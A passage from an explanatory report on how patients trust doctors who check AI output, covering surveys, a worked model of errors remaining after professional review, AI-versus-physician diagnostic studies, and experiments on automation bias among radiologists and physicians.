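Assurances may also make patients less careful. In the survey experiment *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, participants read labels describing an AI device. The odds that they would want a second opinion were about a quarter lower if the label mentioned oversight by a health professional, and more than a third lower if it mentioned regulatory approval. Skipping a second opinion saves everyone time if the oversight is real, but if the oversight is only a quick signature, some patients have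 given up a precaution that might have helped them because of the label.

### What people want the doctor to do

Schaffernak and colleagues came closer to asking about the doctor's check on the AI, because they varied how the doctor used it. In the first of their two experiments, 489 people in Germany read about four eye consultations and rated their trust in the doctor's decisions on a seven-point scale. Trust averaged 5.28 when the doctor used no AI and 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features in the images. It fell to 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis.

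In the second experiment, trust averaged 4.87 when the doctor considered the AI's diagnosis together with the images, 5.35 when the doctor formed an opinion first, and 5.17 without AI. The differences are modest, and even the lowest average was above the middle of the scale.

The participants' written comments help to explain the pattern. Many worried about automation bias, in which a wrong suggestion from the AI sways the doctor, and some wanted the doctor to state a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

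Their worry had less effect on what they said they would do. In the first experiment, willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly between the groups. In the second, it was 5.54 with no AI, 5.89 when the doctor saw the images with only highlighted features added, and 5.38 when the doctor saw them with the AI's diagnosis. The difference between 5.38 and 5.54 was not significant. Schaffernak and colleagues note that every story ended with a worrying result that needed treatment, so people may have been willing to follow the advice just to be safe. A story that ended with an all-clear would have been a harder test, and closer to the situation of the woman with the mammogram.

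The participants were about 25 years old on average, and most were employees studying part-time, so older patients with eye disease might answer differently. The researchers excluded 108 of the 850 respondents to the second experiment because they could not correctly say whether the doctor had given an opinion before looking at the AI output. Including them did not change the overall pattern. But if people miss this detail in a short text, patients are likely to miss it in a real consultation, where it may not come up.

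### What doctors and patients tell each other

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, most said it was highly important for their health care provider to tell them about using AI. Openness to AI in care may be falling. *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*, a news article from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, reports that 42% of 1,007 adults in a 2026 poll for Ohio State University's medical centre were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024.

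These answers are weak evidence of how thoroughly people expect doctors to check the AI's output. Someone might want to know about the AI because she expects the doctor to have checked it, or because she suspects the doctor hasn't. The interviews and the German experiments are better evidence that people expect real checking, although they cover far fewer people and narrower groups.

HealthDay's *Survey Reveals Public Has Negative Perceptions of Physicians Using AI* (2025) describes a study in which 1,276 adults rated fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Participants thought less of doctors whose advertisements mentioned AI. Such results may give doctors a reason not to disclose that they use it.

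Patients also don't always tell their doctors when they have used AI. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had asked chatbots about their health. Many had hidden this from their doctors and presented the chatbot's ideas as their own questions. One feared that the doctor would take it as a sign of distrust. Those who mentioned the chatbot generally said the doctor had responded well.

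### When a chatbot and a doctor agree

This silence matters because patients use the chatbot to judge the doctor. Ding and Wang report that their interviewees often treated agreement between the two as "independent confirmation". One patient with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news. The chatbot and the doctor both attributed the pain to recent meals, and the patient trusted the doctor more afterwards.

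A survey of 546 other chatbot users is consistent with the interviews. People who reported more agreement between chatbot and doctor also tended to trust physicians more, with a correlation of 0.44. This doesn't establish that agreement produces trust, because Ding and Wang did not adjust for other differences between people. Someone who thinks well of both chatbots and doctors might remember them as agreeing.

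The patient with stomach pain is reasoning sensibly if the chatbot and the doctor reached their answers separately and tend to make different mistakes. But suppose the doctor had typed the same symptoms into a clinical assistant built on the same model as the patient's chatbot. If that model tends to overlook ulcers in people who describe their pain in a certain way, it will probably do so both times. The patient would then believe they had two separate opinions, though the second added little to the first. Ding and Wang asked patients how much the chatbot and the doctor had agreed, but did not measure whether the doctors had used AI.

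*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first adds less than a patient would assume, even if the doctor's AI and the patient's chatbot are different models from different companies.

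Patients can also bring the chatbot's answer into the consultation themselves. One of Ding and Wang's interviewees had a painful gum infection and learned from a chatbot that irrigation, or rinsing out the infected area, might relieve it. The dentist first recommended pulling the tooth, but agreed to irrigation when the patient asked about it. This may have been an excellent outcome for the patient, who was afraid of losing the tooth. But the dentist and the chatbot agreed partly because the patient's question came from the chatbot's answer, and a dentist who doesn't know the source of such a question can't take the chatbot's influence into account.

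After the visit, many interviewees asked a chatbot to explain what the doctor had said, and survey respondents who found such explanations helpful also tended to trust physicians more. A patient who asks a chatbot whether the doctor's diagnosis makes sense has not obtained a second diagnosis, and the chatbot may explain the doctor's diagnosis clearly even if it is wrong.

An American experiment shows that agreement can impress people even when it contains no information. In *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 135 adults discussed their stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a doctor. Dr. Alex recommended a type of therapy and then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which agreed or disagreed as the experiment required. Agreement made the recommendation seem more credible, although it also made the doctor seem lazier. Disagreement made the medicine seem more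 uncertain, which reduced trust. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* adds that agreement helped and disagreement hurt only when participants saw Dr. Alex as human-like. This was a small experiment with a simulated doctor, so the size of the effect in a real clinic is unknown.

Disagreement between a chatbot and a doctor can be more useful to a patient than agreement. Ding and Wang's interviewees usually responded to it by asking more questions or seeing another doctor. In one case, a chatbot suggested that radiating pain could be shingles, but the first doctor wanted a breast examination because there was no rash. A second doctor confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and the examination found nothing wrong with the breast. The patient trusted the first doctor less afterwards, but had also been checked more thoroughly than most patients are. Agreement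 gives patients no such reason to keep looking, so they are least likely to discover an error when the chatbot and the doctor both make it.

### Whether the trust is well placed

People's use of AI doesn't always match their stated preference for doctors. West Health, a nonprofit, and the polling company Gallup asked Americans who had recently used AI for health advice why they had done so. Some 42% wanted help outside normal hours, 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider, and 16% couldn't get to a doctor or other provider. PBS reports from the same polling that majorities used AI to prepare for an appointment or to follow one up, so for most of them a doctor was still involved. But Gallup also found that a small share had skipped a visit they would otherwise have made, which left them with no intermediary.

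These studies are hard to compare, partly because "trust" can mean different things. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies and found that only 15 defined the word, each differently. A high trust score might mean that patients believe the doctor checks the AI, that they like the doctor, or that they would accept the treatment anyway.

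None of the studies of patients and the public tests whether patients place more trust in doctors who catch more errors, so the studies can't show whether that trust is well placed. The Norwegian patient's successful hernia operation is very indirect evidence that his trust is well placed. A hospital that does surgery well may also be careful about the software it buys, but he would have had the same good memories if the hospital had never tested PROVIZ.

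The German participants' preference for a doctor who forms an opinion before consulting the AI is more promising, because it concerns how the doctor uses the AI. It would be a good reason for trust if doctors who work in that order catch more of the AI's mistakes, but we can't learn whether they do from patients' ratings.

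## How much protection a professional's check adds

A doctor who reviews an AI system's answers can correct wrong ones, but she can also replace right ones with mistakes. Patients who want a doctor to check the AI are mostly thinking of the corrections. Whether the check protects them depends on how many errors she corrects and how many she introduces, which depends in part on how often the AI is wrong.

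### The errors that remain

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the doctor's catch rate and *f* her false-override rate, measured as a share of the AI's correct answers. The errors she fails to correct make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the errors she introduces make up (1 − e)f. The error rate after the check, *R*, is the sum of the two:

R = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a doctor catches 60% of its errors but overrides 3% of its correct answers. (These numbers are illustrative, as are all those below that don't come from a named study.) She corrects 60 errors and misses 40, but she also changes 27 of the 900 correct answers to wrong ones. Patients therefore get 67 wrong answers instead of 100, and R is 6.7%. Her check reduces errors by about a third, which is less than a catch rate of 60% might suggest.

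Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A doctor who checks them all and catches only 30% of the errors misses 70. If he also changes 27 correct answers to wrong ones, 97 errors remain, so R, the error rate after the check, is 9.7%. The hospital has paid him to review 1,000 cases, and the check has reduced the number of errors by three.

The check neither helps nor harms overall when R equals e, which happens when the doctor corrects as many answers as she spoils. The catch rate at that point is c = (1 − e)f/e, or 27% in this example. A doctor who caught a quarter of the errors would leave patients slightly worse off than if nobody had checked. Some checking is guaranteed to be better than none only if the doctor never overrides a correct answer.

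### What happens when the AI improves

Now suppose a new version of the software is wrong in only 1% of cases, and the doctor works as before. Of 1,000 answers, 10 are wrong, and she corrects 6 of them. But she also spoils about 30 of the 990 correct ones. Patients get about 34 wrong answers, compared with 10 without her, because she now has far fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct answers to spoil.

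| AI error rate | Catch rate | Error rate after the check | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 30% | 9.7% | 7.4% |
| 1% | 60% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 30% | 3.7% | 0.7% |

The false-override rate is 3% in every row. At an AI error rate of 1%, the break-even catch rate would be 297%, so even a doctor who caught every error would do more harm than good. If a doctor catches 60% of errors, the check is worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above about 4.8%.

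A professional who checks a very accurate AI system reduces errors only if she hardly ever overrules it when it is right. If the system is wrong 1% of the time and she catches 60% of its errors, she adds more errors than she removes once she overrides more than about one in 165 of its correct answers. When she disagrees with the system, she therefore has to be right more often than not. This is possible if she steps in only for very good reasons, for example because the scan belongs to another patient or a blood test has already ruled out the diagnosis.

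She could also concentrate on the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. If the software marked 50 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain, and those 50 contained 5 of its 10 errors, she would correct 3 errors and spoil one or two correct answers. Patients would get about 8 wrong answers, compared with 34 if she checked everything.

How well a professional's check works depends on the AI system. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76%, the slightly more accurate system needed human review in 39.2% of cases, while the other needed it in only 29.6%. A hospital could not have known from accuracy alone which system was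 easier to supervise.

The examples so far assume that the catch rate stays the same as the AI improves, but it probably falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that it costs more to keep supervisors vigilant as the AI gets more accurate. A doctor who catches 60% of errors has to review about 17 cases to correct one error when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and about 167 when it is wrong 1% of the time. She would probably examine the last of those 167 cases less carefully than the first.

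Checking also takes up a professional's time. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check of a draft takes 27 minutes, and an error that slips through wastes ten hours. Checking every draft therefore saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The paper's experiment used AI reviewers, most of which checked nothing when the error rate was 2%. People may behave differently, but they face the same trade-off.

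R is not conclusive, because it counts all errors equally. Breast screening programmes knowingly recall several healthy women for every cancer they find, because missing a cancer is so much worse than a needless recall. In the example with the more accurate software, the doctor corrects 6 wrong answers and changes about 30 correct ones to wrong ones. Her check could still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects are more than five times as serious as those she introduces. But if she sometimes dismisses a correct warning of cancer, the errors she introduces include the most serious kind.

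### What a sign-off tells the patient

When a doctor accepts an AI's answer, the chance that it is wrong depends partly on how many of the AI's errors the doctor catches. If the AI gets 10% of 1,000 answers wrong and the doctor catches 60% of those errors, she accepts 40 wrong answers and 873 correct ones, so 4.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. If she catches 30%, she accepts 70 wrong answers, and the share rises to 7.4%. If she signed everything without looking, it would be 10%. The patient can't tell from her signature which figure applies, and the doctor may not know either.

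With the more accurate software, answers the doctor accepts are more reliable, even though the check as a whole does harm. Only 0.4% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 1% of the AI's answers overall. The harm falls on the patients whose doctor overruled the software, which was right for about 30 of about 36 such patients. One of the Norwegian prostate patients worried that a doctor might dismiss an AI's warning in this way. A patient whose doctor overrules the software could reasonably ask what the doctor has noticed that the software missed.

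### When checkers make the same mistakes

If two readers each catch 60% of the AI's errors and work independently, together they miss 16% of the errors (40% × 40%). Now suppose the second reader copies the first half the time. The pair misses 40% of the errors when she copies and 16% when she doesn't, which averages to 28%. Their errors are now correlated, meaning that both readers tend to go wrong on the same cases. This can happen without deliberate copying, since two readers who had the same teacher may overlook the same things.

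Adding a second reader also increases false overrides. If either of the two independent readers can overrule the software, and each overrides 3% of its correct answers, together they override 5.9%. At an AI error rate of 10%, R is then 6.9%, slightly worse than with one reader, because the extra false overrides outweigh the benefit of missing far fewer of the software's errors. A consensus meeting, like the ones in the German screening study, could reverse some of the false overrides, but the colleagues at the meeting may share biases too.

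The doctor and the AI also tend to get the same cases wrong, because difficult cases tend to be difficult for everyone. This limits the share of the AI's errors that the doctor can catch. Suppose each is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent, the doctor would know the right answer in 90 of the 100 cases that the AI got wrong. If half of the doctor's errors fell on those cases, she would know the right answer in only 50 of them, although she would still be right in 90% of cases overall.

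Recent studies suggest that people and AI systems share many of their mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect way of choosing between them could not have gained more than 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. Simply combining their judgments gained 0.4 points. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models also made correlated errors in forecasting, strongly in one set of forecasts and more weakly in another.

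People may also overestimate how much a second opinion adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who combines her own evidence with the AI's. The benefit depends on how much their evidence overlaps, and she loses some of that benefit when she treats overlapping evidence as separate, an error called "correlation neglect". For example, a doctor who reads a suspicious shadow as cancer and becomes almost certain because the AI agrees may be counting the same evidence twice.

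Professionals' overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often they catch an AI's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks related to AI safety. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose. A hospital whose doctors became more accurate after it bought an AI system could easily conclude that they were supervising it well, even if they were catching fewer of its mistakes.

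### AI that outperforms the doctors who check it

On some diagnostic tests, AI systems now do much better than the doctors who would have to check them. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) in *Science*. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revise their ideas as the results come in (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the project, describes the test. The doctor or AI starts with a short case summary, and another AI model reveals further findings only on request.

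According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These scores come from doctors and AI working separately, so they don't measure how often a doctor catches the AI's errors. But they do rule out having a doctor overrule MAI-DxO whenever she had reached a different diagnosis. The final answer would then always be her own, and accuracy on the difficult cases would fall from 83% to 36%.

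A doctor can notice that a proposed diagnosis is wrong even if she couldn't have solved the case herself. She might never have thought of a rare disease, for example, but may still know that the patient's test results rule it out. If the AI is wrong in 17% of cases and she wrongly overrides 3% of its correct answers, she would have to correct only about 15% of its errors to match the accuracy of the AI alone. If she wrongly overrode 10% of the correct answers, she would have to correct 49% of the errors, which seems a lot to ask on cases that most doctors can't solve.

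Older experiments looked at doctors working with AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and scored both their reasoning and their diagnoses. Half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

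GPT-4 alone diagnosed better than the physicians, yet having access to it barely helped them. However, the researchers never gave them GPT-4's finished answer to accept or reject. The physicians had to write their own prompts without training, while the researchers had carefully refined the prompts for testing GPT-4 alone. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that doctors used the chatbot badly than that they overruled good answers.

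*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

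Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which participants saw an AI's answer and then gave their own:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong in 27% of cases with both hotel reviews and bird images, but the people were much better judges of the birds. With the reviews, 31% of the final answers were wrong, so for every 100 reviews, people introduced four more errors than they corrected. With the birds, only 10% of the final answers were wrong, so people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images, or at least 63%.

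*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports on an August 2026 *JAMA* essay that applies this pattern to medicine. In the essay, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who try to correct it will probably make the results worse. They attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion would raise the false-override rate, while automation bias would lower the catch rate, and the same doctor could be prone to both. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four also have financial interests in medical AI.

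The main reply to the meta-analysis is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants in any condition whether their answers were right. Participants typically did about 30 tasks in a single session, without practice. When participants received both explanations from the AI and feedback on the outcome, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse. No experiment had deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the result.

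Doctors have more experience than that, but not necessarily more feedback. Radiologists seldom hear promptly about the cancers they miss, so their work is in that respect closer to the experiments without feedback.

### What only the doctor knows

Written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns by meeting a patient. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected to the earlier MAI-DxO results because the test stripped away the complexity of real practice and kept physicians from using textbooks or asking colleagues. In the *Science* study, physicians who could look things up still scored less than half as well as MAI-DxO, which addresses part of this objection, but the study did not include specialist teams.

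Goh and colleagues likewise warn against using their trial's results to justify AI diagnosis without a physician's oversight, because clinicians had selected and summarised the cases. Neither the physicians nor GPT-4 had to interview anyone or decide which details mattered.

A doctor can catch errors that the AI makes for lack of information. She may notice that a patient is confused and has probably not been taking his tablets, or remember that he always plays down his pain. An AI that has seen only the notes could give the best answer to the case as written and still be wrong about the patient. In a simulation where both have the same facts, overruling that answer would look like a mistake.

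The AI has so far kept its advantage in real cases, though. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, which included cases from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. On those cases, an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. The hospital had already treated these patients, so the model still depended on what staff had observed and written down.

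The argument from private information is also weaker in some specialties than in others. In mammography, for example, the radiologist and the software look at much the same images. When a doctor does know something the AI doesn't, she could often tell it. That might improve the AI's answer a great deal, but she would be supplying information, and someone would still have to check the answer.

The next test of MAI-DxO may help show how much doctors can add. EconoTimes reports that patients at Beth Israel Deaconess will talk to the system directly, while doctors assess the same patients independently. If the researchers compare the results case by case, they could count how often the doctors are right when MAI-DxO is wrong.

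## Automation bias among professionals

A doctor who looks less closely because an AI system has already given an answer will miss errors she could have caught alone. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation in place of one's own search and judgment. It threatens two of the claims behind delegated trust: that professionals use their judgment on the answers they sign, and that they use it independently of the AI. Researchers have studied it mostly by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice.

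### What counts as automation bias

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it did better at monitoring. Those who had it made errors of omission, missing events because the computer had not pointed them out, and errors of commission, following its recommendations even though their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted them.

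A radiologist makes an error of omission if she overlooks a cancer because the software marked nothing, and an error of commission if she recalls a healthy woman because it marked a harmless shadow. She can avoid errors of commission by examining what the software marked, but to avoid errors of omission she has to search the whole image as if the software weren't there, which takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

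Radiologists sometimes use "omission" and "commission" to describe the outcome instead. In AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, an omission is any cancer that the reader calls normal. The two usages differ when software labels an examination "normal", as the German product does. If the label is wrong and the radiologist believes it, the missed cancer is an omission by outcome but a commission in the aviation sense, because the radiologist acted on a wrong recommendation.

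Automation bias, which means giving an automated system's output too much credit, is easy to confuse with complacency and anchoring. Complacency means monitoring a system too little because you expect it to work, and it often leads to errors of omission. But a doctor can study an AI's diagnosis with full attention and still give it too much credit. Anchoring means giving too much weight to whichever answer came first, including the doctor's own, so it can protect her from bad advice if she formed an opinion before seeing it. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* describes a simulation with six breast radiologists that counted automation bias and anchoring separately. In cases where the AI's output was deliberately at odds with the images, automation bias occurred in 36.1% and anchoring in 33.9%.

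Automation bias is hard to distinguish from reasonable deference. Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time, the software is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the software is right in about 77% of cases. If she has nothing else to go on, she should side with the software whenever they disagree. She would then catch none of its errors, but that would not show that she was biased. If the software were right only 75% of the time, it would be right in about 35% of disagreements, and siding with it would be a mistake.

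A professional is biased if she gives the software more weight than its record justifies, or if she stops looking for evidence that the case in front of her is an exception. She may not know enough about the software to tell whether she is giving it too much weight.

Some studies use a cruder test. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This is easy to score, but it includes mistakes the residents would have made without AI, so researchers also need to know how people perform without the AI to measure how much it contributed.

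Negligence is a judgment about what someone owed to others, whatever the psychological cause. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that malpractice law defines negligence as departing from the customary standard of care. A doctor can be biased without being negligent if the same advice would have swayed most careful colleagues. Signing a stack of reports unread because he wants to go home can be negligent even though bias plays no part.

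### A trial with trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors trained in AI are still prone to automation bias. The 44 participants, from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

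Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), and could also use their usual references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, based on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

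Physicians offered unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Consulting the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in both groups did so.

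The average understates the effect of the planted errors, because only three of the six cases contained them. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians given wrong advice would have scored about 62% on the altered cases. The effect was presumably larger among those who read the wrong advice, since some physicians never consulted it.

GPT-4o is an old model by now, but its age matters less here because the researchers chose the errors and were testing the physicians. A newer model would make fewer errors, but they might be harder to spot if the obvious ones disappear first.

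The trial shows only that physicians were still prone to error after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, it had no untrained physicians to compare them with, so the course may have helped a good deal.

### Whether it matters that the advice came from a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A respected colleague or a misprinted textbook might mislead a physician just as easily. If so, Qazi and colleagues would have found only that bad advice leads to bad decisions, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for it.

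To settle this, researchers would need to give another group of physicians identical wrong recommendations but attribute them to an experienced colleague. If these did as much harm as the ones physicians believed came from ChatGPT, automation would have little to do with the harm. If they did less, the objection would fail.

To measure the harm of wrong advice separately, researchers would also need a group with no advice. The comparison group in the trial received mostly good advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of wrong recommendations with the loss of helpful ones. If unaided physicians would also have scored about 62% on the three altered cases, the wrong advice did no harm, and the trial measured only how much good advice helps. That seems unlikely, since the physicians in the American GPT-4 trial scored 74% with conventional resources, but those were different doctors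 and cases.

An earlier experiment comes close to the first of these tests. In 2021, as Sánchez reports, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians identical incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This supports the objection, at least for short advice from a system the physicians had never used. The experiment didn't test what happens after a year of working with software that is nearly always right, which is closer to the situation in the aviation studies. Sánchez also suggests that a chatbot's fluent language could make the bias worse, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

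The objection is not very reassuring for a patient. She relies on her doctor to catch the AI's mistakes, and it makes little difference to her whether he misses them because he trusts AI too much or because he trusts all advice too much. A doctor also asks colleagues about only a few cases, while he might consult an AI system about every one, and copies of the same model are more likely to make the same mistake than colleagues at different hospitals. The objection matters more when deciding how to reduce these errors, because if physicians trust all advice too much, teaching them about the particular weaknesses of language models will only partly solve the problem.

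People also can't easily tell when advice has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, so the chatbot was more likely to help than hurt. But both groups rated its influence on their reasoning higher than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed. They apparently noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds but couldn't tell whether the change was for the better.

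### Drafts that doctors send to patients

Doctors also sign text that AI has written for them. Biro and colleagues (2025) studied this with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to messages from fictitious patients, edited them if necessary and "sent" them. Four drafts contained serious errors, listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

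According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. For each draft, at least four others must have edited the text but left the error in, so a hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have misjudged them.

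The physicians nevertheless liked the drafts. Nineteen of the 20 found them helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians grew complacent as they went along because most of the drafts were fine.

It is hard to excuse these errors as reasonable deference to the AI, because the physicians had the patients' messages in front of them and recognising a possible blood clot is a basic part of their job. But the experiment had no group of physicians who wrote the replies from scratch. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without the AI, so we can't say how many of the errors got through because of it.

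Two of the four errors were failures to mention something urgent. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, explains that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing instead of correcting what is there. More encouragingly, the same paper reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One possible reason is that someone who was at the appointment already knows what the note should contain. Biro's physicians had nothing to compare the draft against unless they stopped to work out their own reply.

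Doctors in real clinics seem to be choosier about AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, which followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital for 16 weeks, clinicians started from the draft for 529 of 919 messages. They kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227 of these. A clinician who rewrites nearly everything has in effect written her own reply, so she is less exposed to the draft's mistakes. But this protection exists largely because the drafts aren't very useful, and it could disappear as they improve.

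### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers made up a suggested category for each mammogram and led the radiologists to believe it came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

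A later experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested a similar question with nine readers and 20 scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery, and in some scans the AI had marked one where there was none. Each reader saw the scans both with and without the AI's marks. Both experiments grouped the readers by experience:

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Aneurysm-free brain scans rated clear, no AI | The same scans rated clear, false AI mark |
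|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The inexperienced mammogram readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. You would see roughly this pattern if they followed the suggestion four times out of five, whether or not it was correct. The very experienced readers did better, but they still gave the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

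The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases. Given how often readers caught wrong suggestions and overrode correct ones, their final ratings would be wrong in about 38% of cases for inexperienced readers, 36% for the middle group and 29% for the most experienced. Only the most experienced group improved on the suggestions, by about one percentage point.

It would be unfair to call all of this bias, because ten correct suggestions in a row are a reason to trust the source, and the researchers included them to build that trust. Sánchez adds that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for anyone. The experiment also had no unaided reading of the same mammograms, so it can't show how often the radiologists would have been wrong anyway. It is good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but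 not good evidence of how often this matters in practice.

The brain scan experiment did include unaided readings. False marks made inexperienced readers much more suspicious of healthy arteries but had no visible effect on the most experienced. This difference could be partly luck, since each group had only 30 readings. It could also reflect the task, because some of the false marks were on harmless variants in the shape of an artery, which an expert may recognise at once. The boundary between two BI-RADS categories is vaguer, so a radiologist has less basis for overruling the software.

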